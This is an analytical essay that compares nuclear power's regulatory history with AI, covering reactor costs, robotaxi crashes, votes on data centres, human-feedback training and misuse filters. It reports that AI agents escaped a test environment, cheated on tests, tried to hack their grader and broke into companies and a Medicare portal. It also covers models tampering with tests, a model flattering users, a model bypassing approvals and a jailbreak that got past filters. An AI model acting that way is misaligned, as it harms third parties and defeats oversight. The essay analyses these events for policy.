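Rules tightened before and after the Three Mile Island accident. The NRC's standards for checking construction work became more specific during the 1970s, when the amount of cable used also nearly doubled. According to Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, but by the late 1970s the same types of reactor routinely took 150 to 200. This supports the critics, because much of the tightening came before any American reactor had a major accident.

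The accident then made things much worse. On construction sites, the amount of steel and concrete workers installed per hour fell sharply between 1979 and 1980, and over the whole period it fell five to six times as fast as in the construction industry generally. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that campaigns for nuclear power, says in *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* that after the accident costs "went through the roof" for plants then under construction, about a third of the American fleet. So even strong supporters of nuclear power agree that the accident drove up costs, and it did so partly through regulation.

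None of this changes the earlier finding that companies stopped ordering reactors mainly because demand for electricity had slowed, and that no reactor was cancelled because of regulation alone.

### France, South Korea and the argument over data

Nuclear construction costs rose much more slowly in many countries than in the United States, and fell in some places and periods, according to *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016). The paper uses overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all reactors ever built, and concludes that there is "no inherent cost escalation trend" in nuclear technology. These results count against the view that safety made nuclear power expensive everywhere, because costs should then have soared in every country that built reactors.

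France built most of its reactors in a single national programme. Costs rose there too, but far less steeply than in America, and Eash-Gates and colleagues cite research that found savings when one firm built several plants of the same model. South Korea did better still. According to Devanney, Korean companies could build for about $2.50 per watt of capacity as late as 2013, the price at which he thinks nuclear power can compete with coal.

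This is good evidence that something went wrong specifically in America, but it does not show that the radiation rules were responsible. France and South Korea also apply ALARA. Works in Progress' *The bad science behind expensive nuclear* blames ALARA for high costs, but also calls it an internationally accepted principle. National regulators may interpret it differently, but France and South Korea also each had one dominant state-owned power company that repeatedly ordered similar plants, while dozens of American companies ordered their own.

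The data are also disputed. In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) accused Lovering and her co-authors of selecting their data and ignoring known problems with the French figures. Eash-Gates and colleagues add that independently checked costs are largely missing for South Korea, China and Japan.

Koomey and colleagues also objected to the use of overnight costs, which leave out interest. The omission matters a great deal for America, where interest made up about 35 percent of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65 percent for those begun in the mid-1970s. A plant with an overnight cost of $1 billion would cost about $1.5 billion in total at the earlier share and almost $2.9 billion at the later one. Some of that increase came from high interest rates, which had nothing to do with safety. The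 rest came from delays, some of which were caused by regulation.

### Safer plants that produced more electricity

American reactors that were already running became safer and produced more electricity, whereas the critics' account implies that more safety means less electricity. According to the Energy Information Administration, the average American capacity factor, the share of a plant's maximum possible output that it actually produces, rose from 56 percent in 1980 to 88 percent in 2000. It has been above 90 percent for most of the years since. For 100 gigawatts of reactors, raising the capacity factor from 56 to 92 percent adds as much electricity as building 39 more large reactors. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the same period.

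One possible reason is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the reactor owners founded in 1979, a few months after the Three Mile Island accident. Its inspectors regularly visit and grade every plant, and company heads see how their plants compare with everyone else's. The industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. Owners accepted this because another accident at the worst-run plant might have closed all the others. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an opinion article from October 2026, Akhil Bhardwaj argues that AI companies are hostages of one another in the same way and could learn from the nuclear industry's success in regulating itself.

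The timing fits this story only loosely. The average capacity factor was about 65 percent in 1978, fell after the accident, and was still only 57 percent in 1986, so any improvement from INPO took most of a decade to show up in the averages. Plants were also changing in other ways, such as using better fuel and stopping for less time to refuel. The industry wasn't relying on self-regulation alone either, since the NRC could shut down any plant that ignored INPO's advice.

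Stronger evidence comes from a change in who owned the plants. Around 2000, about half of American reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to independent companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to make money. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes at these reactors with changes at reactors that were not sold, and found that safety improved and generation rose after the sales. Davis and Wolfram had already found dramatic improvements in output at the sold plants, according to *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019).

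One reason, Benson suggests, is that a utility with regulated prices earns a return on its investment whether or not it runs the plant well, while an independent owner earns nothing when a reactor is shut down. Much of the maintenance that prevents shutdowns also prevents accidents. Crawford had complained that Devanney's book left out the guaranteed profits of American utilities. Those guarantees may also help explain high construction costs, since a company that can pass its costs on to customers has less reason to control them.

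Hausman counted fires, serious enforcement actions by regulators and events that could start an accident. In a summary for an LSE blog (2014), she describes her estimates as noisy because such events are rare. A drop in these smaller failures also does not prove that a meltdown has become less likely. The sales freed owners from price regulation but not from the NRC's safety rules, so the study is not evidence that reactors would be as safe without those rules.

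### Containment buildings and licences

Crawford distinguishes safety engineering from the way nuclear power was regulated, which avoids much of the quarrel between Ng and Russell. In a discussion on his Roots of Progress newsletter, he said that much nuclear safety work "was very good!" and that containment buildings were part of the reason nobody died at Three Mile Island. He blamed "a review-and-approval model" that gave regulators no incentive to balance costs against benefits. For AI, he wants effective safety engineering but not an agency that would do what the nuclear regulators did.

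It is useful to distinguish containment from licensing, which people lump together as safety work. Containment is a technical safeguard that lets a plant suffer a serious failure without hurting the people outside, and it costs a few percent of the plant's price. Licensing is regulation, and a badly designed licensing system can add years of delay without making anybody safer.

Regulation and safety are harder to separate than Crawford suggests. American regulators required containment buildings and would not have licensed Three Mile Island without one, whereas Chernobyl had none. A company might have decided to pay for containment anyway, to protect its investment or satisfy insurers, but the approval system that Crawford criticizes deserves at least part of the credit for the building at Three Mile Island.

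One reader of the newsletter objected that hardly anyone wants no safety at all, and that the real trouble with AI is a demand for "too much safety too soon", when nobody can foresee which measures will work. But engineers can sometimes foresee what will work, as they did with containment buildings. They had been putting these around American power reactors for about two decades before one had to hold in the products of a meltdown. They could plan for this because they understood roughly what a meltdown would release, whereas there is much less agreement about what a serious failure of an advanced AI system would look like.

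### What the rival accounts imply for AI

The two explanations of nuclear power's decline lead people to disagree mostly about regulating AI and deliberately slowing it down. Those who believe accidents ruined nuclear power have reason to support whatever makes a serious AI accident less likely, including regulation. Those who blame overregulation can still support technical research and many safeguards, as Crawford does with containment. Ng uses his version of the history to argue against slowing AI down and against broad rules on its development, and he accepts rules only on harmful uses.

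Even Devanney wants regulators. He proposes firm dose limits, supervised tests of real reactors instead of years of paper analysis, confidential reporting of mistakes (as in aviation), and arbitrators who could overrule the NRC. He would also fund the agency through a tax on nuclear electricity, so that its budget grew with the industry. An AI regulator could similarly test actual models and be required to consider the benefits of releasing them. People worried about accidents and people worried about overregulation could both accept much of this.

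Nuclear history provides less evidence about pacing, because no country slowed its reactor programme for years so that safety research could catch up. The closest American example is the ten months after Three Mile Island when regulators issued no operating licences, a pause much too short to explain the thirty years without new orders.

Better cost data would help settle the dispute. Researchers could trace a whole plant's extra engineering hours to particular rules, redesigns and management failures, as Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to do for one building. They could also compare the full costs, including interest, of the same reactor design in different countries. Westinghouse's newest large reactor, the AP1000, would be a good candidate because both China and the United States have built it, though the two countries differ in wages and experience as well as rules.

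The United States has also begun to change how it licenses reactors, which is close to an experiment on whether regulation held nuclear power back. In October 2026 the NRC finished a rule meant to settle most legal challenges to licence applications in about a year, and the simplest in about six months (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). Another new NRC rule lets companies rely on approvals that the Energy Department or the Department of War has already given to a demonstration reactor of the same design. The agency has also proposed a broader overhaul of licensing (American Nuclear Society, *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*, 2026).

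If reactors approved under these rules cost far less than recent American ones, the critics' case against the old licensing system will look much stronger. If they are just as late and expensive, then management, financing and lack of practice will look like the bigger problems. Even if costs fell, Russell's claim about backlash would remain untested until a reactor approved under the lighter rules had a serious accident.

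## Whether accidents and public distrust are limiting AI

If AI follows the path that Russell sees in nuclear power, accidents will turn the public against it, governments will restrict it, and people will lose benefits they could have had. Self-driving cars are the clearest test so far, because they use AI, they have had serious accidents, and enough time has passed to see what happened afterwards.

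### Self-driving cars

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it switched, it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during tests and relied on an employee in the driver's seat to intervene, but she was looking at her phone.

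Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests. The company stopped testing everywhere for nine months and sold its self-driving division in 2020. In surveys by the American Automobile Association, the share of American drivers who would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63 percent in late 2017 to 73 percent after the crash. But in December 2018, Waymo, Google's sister company, began charging passengers for rides in several Phoenix suburbs, including Tempe.

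On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and knocked her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. She survived with severe injuries. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later admitted filing a false report with federal regulators. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion, and blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding.

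Cruise's record had been poor before the accident. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed significantly more often per mile in San Francisco than human Uber drivers, while Waymo's crashed less often. Cruise had driven only about 750,000 miles without a human driver, and the count included minor crashes. Still, the DMV suspended Cruise, which had the worse record, and let Waymo continue operating.

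Waymo then grew quickly. By the end of 2025, its cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human at the wheel, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). They drove another 100 million in the following six months. The company now provides more than half a million rides a week. It completed 1.53 million rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month there, but its cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

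Several comparisons suggest that these cars are much safer than human drivers.

| What the comparison counts | Waymo's driverless miles | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | 88% fewer for property damage, 92% fewer for injury |
| Crashes, in a study by an insurers' research institute | About 50 million | 68% fewer |
| Crashes that injured someone, by Waymo's count | Over 270 million | 82% fewer |
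| Crashes that caused serious injury or death, by Waymo's count | Over 270 million | 95% fewer |

Waymo's researchers estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, an earlier study that covers 56.7 million miles, explains the method. Its human crash rates come from police reports and state mileage data for the same places, types of road and types of vehicle. Its data on Waymo's crashes come from reports that companies must file with the federal road safety agency, and include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

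The company's figure for serious crashes rests on few events. Waymo calculates that its cars had 55 fewer than human drivers would have had. If that is a 95 percent reduction, Waymo had about three and humans would have had about 58. The difference is too large to be luck, but 270 million miles is not enough to compare deaths reliably, because American drivers on average cause only about three deaths over that distance. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the study by the insurers' institute, not Waymo, which also found a large difference, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars and 4.06 for human drivers.

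Regulators have still restricted Waymo. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a closed construction area on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt and there were no collisions, but on 11 November the DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it. The DMV had already restricted the service in May over similar incidents. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher interviewed for *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), thinks the public will not be satisfied with cars that are only as safe as human drivers. He said the technology has "gotta be magnitudes safer" to expand.

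The accidents hurt the companies that had them, as one would expect from Russell's argument. They did much less damage to the technology, because regulators could withdraw one company's permit, or bar it from one kind of road, without stopping everyone else. Germany's government, by contrast, closed reactors that had not had an accident. Waymo had driven only about 7 million driverless miles when a Cruise car dragged the woman. A nationwide ban then would have prevented nearly all the later rides, and most of the serious crashes that Waymo's cars seem to have avoided would have happened. This supports both Russell's point about the value of avoiding accidents and his critics' warning about overreacting to them.

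### Aviation and gene therapy

Jet travel grew despite early crashes. The first jet airliner, the British Comet, began carrying passengers in 1952, and in early 1954 two of them broke up in flight. Britain grounded the Comet. Investigators traced the failures to metal fatigue in the cabin, and other manufacturers used that finding. The Comet lost most of its market to Boeing, but jet travel boomed. Arnold Barnett, an MIT statistician, has calculated that an airline passenger's risk of dying fell from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Over roughly the same decades, yearly passenger numbers rose more than tenfold. When two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, American regulators grounded that model for 20 months, and people kept flying in other planes. The history of airships fits the nuclear story better. The fire that destroyed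 the *Hindenburg* in 1937 ended passenger travel by airship, although aeroplanes were already overtaking airships.

Gene therapy, which treats disease by putting working genes into a patient's cells, had a long slump and then recovered. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a rare liver disorder, died four days after receiving an experimental treatment at the University of Pennsylvania. His immune system reacted violently to the virus that carried the gene. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that the researchers had not properly reported earlier side effects, and it stopped the institute's human trials. Children in a French trial then developed leukaemia, and in January 2003 the FDA halted 27 more trials. The first gene therapy for an inherited disease did not reach American patients until 2017. Fear and restrictions caused some of that delay, but the early treatments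 were dangerous, and researchers needed years to find safer viruses.

People can support opposite theories about how accidents affect an industry by choosing different examples. Nuclear power and airships suggest that accidents ruin an industry, while jets suggest that an industry can learn from them and grow. To estimate how often accidents lead to lasting restrictions, researchers would need a list of technologies chosen without regard to what became of them, and neither Russell nor his critics start from one. The availability of substitutes probably matters too. Germany could burn coal when it closed its reactors, but airlines had no other fast way to take passengers across an ocean.

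### The two incidents of 2026

Until 2026, most harm from general-purpose AI, such as chatbots and agents that carry out long tasks on a computer, came from bad answers or from people who misused it. But that July, OpenAI disclosed that hundreds of its agents had found a way to exchange messages during tests in an isolated computer environment. They got out, cheated on the tests and broke into the systems of several companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts freely available AI models. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the targets had nothing to do with the agents' task, and that the agents also tried to hack the system that graded them. Investigators had tens of thousands of messages to read, many of them excited. Tidy (2026), in *Why some experts increasingly fear AI will take over*, attributes the excitement to the agents imitating how human hackers and programmers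 write.

Nobody was hurt, and Amodei calls the economic damage minimal. The alarm was about what the agents had done without instructions. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote an independent report on the incident, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over much of the internet. He runs a competitor of OpenAI, but he said his own company had also had similar, though less severe, incidents.

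The other incident also happened before the public knew about either. In June, an OpenAI agent working on a health research task broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It opened both public and non-public files, according to Coker (2026) in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. The Australian government did not learn of this until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and an OpenAI executive apologised to members of parliament in October, as White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

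Australia responded with the most detailed plans. In November its government announced an AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties on companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report security incidents quickly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a possible new crime for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm their models then cause. The incident also led to closer scrutiny of applications to build data centres in Australia, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026).

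A U.S. Senate subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September on how to protect the country against attacks by AI agents. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, described the OpenAI case and similar patterns elsewhere in the industry (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The British government was considering a "kill switch" law that would let it make companies turn off a dangerous model, but Tidy reports that talks were slow. OpenAI voluntarily slowed some of its own work. Amodei gave two reasons for pacing, the OpenAI incident and the fact that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

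As with Three Mile Island, the direct harm was small and the political reaction was large. But the reaction has mostly produced plans to inspect developers and hold them responsible. Australia's cybersecurity minister even said the government should use AI to find weaknesses in its own systems before attackers do. Australia's new laws will not take effect until 2027, so if they deprive people of any benefits, little of that loss has happened yet.

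### The votes on data centres

American voters have imposed more immediate limits by restricting data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures about data centres, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46. *America's AI backlash will change the world* (nuclear-news, 2026) reproduces the Telegraph article that reported this count. The count matches the results of a tracker that Alex Lundry built for the election. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a lower total, using figures from Ballotpedia, a reference site on American elections. The two trackers probably used different criteria for which measures to count, since some on Lundry's list never mention data centres.

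*Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that the side favoring restrictions received 73 percent of about 260,000 votes. Support varied by ballot question.

| Type of measure | Number | Average share for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether to allow data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Decision on a particular project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Temporary halt | 7 | 74% |
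| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Rule on procedure that does not mention data centres | 5 | 51% |

The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, set financial conditions for very large data centres that want a tax break, and 87 percent voted for it. Supporters of restrictions lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people. Voters there rejected an extra review for large industrial projects. The review might have affected a $3 billion data centre nearby.

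The 46-to-one result exaggerates how united the country is, because such measures are most likely to reach the ballot where many residents already object to a project, and 21 of the 47 were in Ohio. But in national exit polls by NBC and CBS, 76 percent of voters also opposed a data centre in their own community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans were opposed too, though they still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

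It is harder to tell how much the issue affected votes for Congress. In the NBC poll, 56 percent said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor. But a survey by the polling firm TrueDot, which OpenAI paid for, showed that such answers depend on the wording. TrueDot asked a random half of respondents how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and only 33 percent said yes. Just 3 percent of the whole sample named data centres as their most important issue. OpenAI may have welcomed that result, but assigning the questions at random is a sound way to test the effect of wording.

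The election could still limit AI considerably. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans. Texas's next governor, Gina Hinojosa, wants to halt new projects until the state passes laws on their water and electricity use, among other things. The governor she defeated had already told regulators in September to stop issuing permits. Goldman Sachs estimated that about 45 percent of planned US data centre capacity is in states likely to restrict data centres.

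That figure is the capacity exposed to restrictions, and the country may lose less than that, because companies can move a project to another state and a temporary halt may end once a legislature has passed its rules. If restrictions make computing power scarcer, AI will become more expensive or improve more slowly, and most of the users who lose out will live far from the towns that voted.

### Trust and use

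People have used AI more without coming to trust it. In a survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries, published by the University of Melbourne and KPMG in 2025, 66 percent said they used AI regularly, but only 46 percent were willing to trust it. In 2025, half of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021.

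AI use rose fast over the same period. ChatGPT had about 400 million weekly users in February 2025 and 800 million that October. In Gallup's surveys, the share of American employees who used AI at work at least a few times a year grew from 21 percent in 2023 to 45 percent in the third quarter of 2025. These figures predate the incidents of 2026, so they cannot show whether those incidents deterred anyone. But in September 2026, when the OpenAI agents were widely in the news, Tidy reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were still growing fast.

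Distrust may limit use in ways these totals don't measure. An employee who tries a chatbot a few times a year counts as a user even if she checks every answer and never gives it important work. Some people also use AI because their employers expect it. The figures show that there is no general boycott of AI, but people might still get more out of it if they trusted it more.

### What causes the hostility

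Russell attributes backlash against AI to accidents. Andrew Ng and other critics of safety advocates blame campaigns that frighten people. Some evidence supports each explanation, but neither accounts for much of the opposition to data centres.

That opposition was already strong when OpenAI disclosed the first of the 2026 incidents in July, so the incidents cannot have started it. Axios' *These states don't want data centers in their backyards* (2026) counted at least 11 states that had proposed limits or bans between late 2025 and April. That month, after a local group collected signatures, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, passed what Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) calls the first ballot measure of its kind. A Gallup survey from earlier in the year, cited in McDowell News' *Data center politics* (2026), found that about 71 percent of adults opposed a data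 centre in their area. The November exit polls found 76 percent, but they questioned only voters, so even this small rise may not be real.

Cost seems to be the biggest reason people oppose data centres. When TrueDot asked voters what worried them about the centres, 23 percent chose higher electricity bills, 15 percent harm from AI, 15 percent strain on the power grid and 13 percent water use. Many voters were also angry at officials. In Wilmington, Ohio, the city council rezoned 546 acres for data centres. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but residents still overturned the rezoning in November, with about 80 percent of the vote.

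Opposition to data centres also grows as they get closer to home. When Stockton University polled people in New Jersey, they split evenly, 40 percent to 40, on data centres in the country as a whole, but 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent in their own town. This pattern fits concern about noise, land and electricity prices rather than fear of dangerous AI, since a model that escaped from a data centre in Texas could do as much damage in New Jersey as one that escaped from a local one. Some of the 40 percent who opposed data centres nationally may still fear AI itself.

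Research on catastrophic risk would do little to address most of these complaints. Aligning a model well barely changes how much electricity it uses, and could put more people out of work because employers could rely on the model. Companies might win over more towns by paying for new power lines or promising that residents' bills will not rise.

Worries about children are different, because product safeguards can address them. Character.AI offers conversations with invented characters. In 2024 a 14-year-old Florida boy who had grown attached to one of its chatbots killed himself, and his mother sued the company. California passed a law in October 2025 that requires companies with such chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. That autumn Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. These events do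 follow Russell's sequence of harm, outrage and restriction. Better safeguards from the start might have spared the company the restriction, but they would have been unrelated to the risk of extinction.

The best evidence that accidents cause hostility comes from the places where the accidents happened. Australia's government announced its regulator in direct response to the Medicare breach, and California acted against Cruise and Waymo after particular incidents. These cases are easier to interpret than national polls because the officials gave their reasons and acted within weeks or months. They show that an accident can lead a government to act even when it has little effect on wider public opinion.

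The argument that alarm campaigns raised public concern about AI rests partly on timing. The largest increase in concern in Pew's surveys came between December 2022 and August 2023, when the share of Americans more concerned than excited rose from 38 to 52 percent. No major AI accident happened in those months, but prominent researchers and company heads signed two widely reported letters. They called for a six-month pause in one and compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war in the other. Jacob Coxon's warning also reached a huge audience in September 2026.

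Most Americans also first heard about ChatGPT in those months of 2023, and many began to wonder whether it could do their jobs. Pew's surveys cannot separate the effect of that experience from the effect of the letters. The British trial by Social Change Lab counts against the idea that talk of extinction caused most of the distrust, since messages about extinction mobilised people far less than messages about the environment or jobs. The trial does not rule out a weaker version of Ng's complaint, that campaigners who fear extinction have stirred up anger about water and electricity instead. They may have done so in some places, but residents can notice higher electricity bills without an outside campaign. About 80 percent of Americans who have lived in the same home for three years say their electricity bill has gone up, according to Consumer Reports figures that Lundry cites.

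Accidents and campaigns can also work together. Coxon's warning would probably have attracted much less attention if OpenAI's agents had not broken into other companies' computers a few months before, just as the coal industry's arguments against nuclear power gained force after Chernobyl. To separate the two effects, pollsters would need to have asked the same people the same questions before and after 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed the incident, and again after Coxon resigned in September. A jump in distrust in July would suggest that the incident was the cause, or the publicity if the jump came only in September.

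## How safety work makes AI systems usable, and what it costs users

Safety work can also produce benefits when there is no accident or scare to set off a backlash. People have little use for a system that ignores their requests, and a developer may refuse to sell one that anybody could turn into a weapon. These direct benefits are easier to check than Russell's prediction about public anger, because the products are already in use.

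### Training from human feedback

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. This teaches it a great deal about the world but doesn't teach it to follow instructions. When OpenAI's researchers told GPT-3, their leading model in 2020, to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced similar requests, such as one to explain gravity to a six-year-old.

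The remedy came from alignment research. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to give a machine a goal that nobody could write down as a formula. They showed a person pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip looked more like a backflip. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices.

Ouyang and colleagues applied the idea to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They called the result InstructGPT and made it in four steps:

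1. Contractors, about 40 in all, wrote good answers to a set of requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The model wrote several answers to each of many other requests, and the contractors ranked them from best to worst.
3. The researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings by giving every answer a score.
4. GPT-3 wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and the training program adjusted GPT-3 so that high-scoring answers became more likely.

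The scores in step 3 have an exact meaning. If answer A has the score *r*(A) and answer B the score *r*(B), the reward model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

Equal scores give 50 percent, a one-point lead gives 73 percent, and a two-point lead gives 88 percent. Step 4 also penalizes GPT-3 for differing too much from the model of step 1. Without this penalty, GPT-3 could learn to give strange answers that the reward model overrates and people would dislike.

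People preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with extra training, to those of the original GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had only 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and GPT-3 had 175 billion. When both had 175 billion, people preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3 first received examples of good answers to copy. In tasks such as summarising a text, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. The extra training of the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

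The small model had become better at using what it knew in the way people wanted, as judged by contractors whom OpenAI had chosen and instructed, though it had not learned more than the big one. That improvement was enough to turn a curiosity into a product. OpenAI trained ChatGPT by nearly the same method and released it in November 2022, so a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people came to use owed much of its appeal to alignment research.

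Developers have since changed nearly every step. Anthropic's constitutional AI, also from 2022, replaces many of the human judges with a model that judges answers against a written list of principles. Direct preference optimisation, from 2023, trains a model on the comparisons themselves, without a reward model. Since late 2024 the leading developers have also trained models heavily on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems and programs that must pass a test.

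Models can learn to exploit any of these scores. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company had begun using users' thumbs-up ratings as an extra reward, and people like praise. A model rewarded for passing tests may learn to tamper with them, leaving a programmer with broken code that appears to work. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the company's September 2026 model tried to cheat less often than the previous one and was less likely to ignore explicit constraints. It still sometimes bypassed approvals it was supposed to wait for.

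The OpenAI agents that broke into other companies' systems had also cheated on their tests. The two behaviors may therefore have a common cause, and work on the cheating that annoys programmers may also reduce the break-ins that alarm governments.

### Filters that allow a general release

Training shapes what a model tends to do, but a determined user can often write prompts that get around it. Developers therefore add separate filters to the most capable models. In April 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release, and gave it only to selected organisations that defend important software. On 9 June it released a similar model, Claude Fable 5, to everyone.

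The main change was to the safeguards. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, flag requests about hacking, dangerous biology and a few other subjects, and an older, less capable model answers those requests instead. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which announced the November versions, describes the two as "the same underlying model". Fable is available to all users because it has strong filters. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser ones.

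The filters gave ordinary users a model that only a limited group would otherwise have had. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that waiting for more precise filters would have delayed Fable's release by weeks or months. This wider access counts as a benefit of safety work only if Anthropic would have held the model back without the filters. A more reckless developer could have released it unfiltered, which would have given users all its capabilities immediately but also allowed any attacks that followed.

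But the government might not have allowed that. Three days after the release, it ordered Anthropic to keep Fable from all foreign nationals, and Anthropic said it could comply only by suspending the model for everybody. According to *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risk, the order reportedly followed a warning from Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the filters. Anthropic objected that probably no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that Fable's filters were much better than any before them. *AISN #75* counters that Anthropic itself had thought the model too dangerous to release without filters, so filters that people can easily get past leave much the same danger.

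Fable came back at the start of July with a new classifier that stopped the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Customers had lost the model for nearly three weeks because of a weakness in a safeguard. Better filters in June or a government that tolerated more risk might have prevented this.

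In November Anthropic stopped the general release of new frontier (most advanced) models until it could improve its misuse filters. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the filters "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Fortune's headline on *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, so investors seem not to have expected a large loss. How much longer users will wait for the new models depends on how quickly Anthropic improves the filters.

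### Software that comes with a proof

Filters limit what a model will do for an attacker, while other technical work lets people rely on a model's output without having to trust the model. Testing a program covers some inputs, whereas a formal proof shows that a certain failure cannot happen on any permitted input. A small program called a proof checker verifies every step of the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models are well suited to writing such proofs. Their tendency to make things up does no harm here, because "the proof checker will reject any invalid proof" and the model has to try again.

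Such proofs used to take too much expert labour for most software projects. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took experts about 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in this work, published proofs by Claude for 123 open-source libraries, code that many other programs share. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the proofs as a defence against AI that can now easily find and exploit bugs in ordinary software.

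Claude worked from existing "fuzz tests", which feed a library huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. The researchers converted each test into a mathematical statement that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the program crash, and Claude then had to prove it. The proofs run to about 180 million lines. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian report on the project, gives about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. The proofs are too long for anyone to read, so the checker verifies them instead. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads a common file format.

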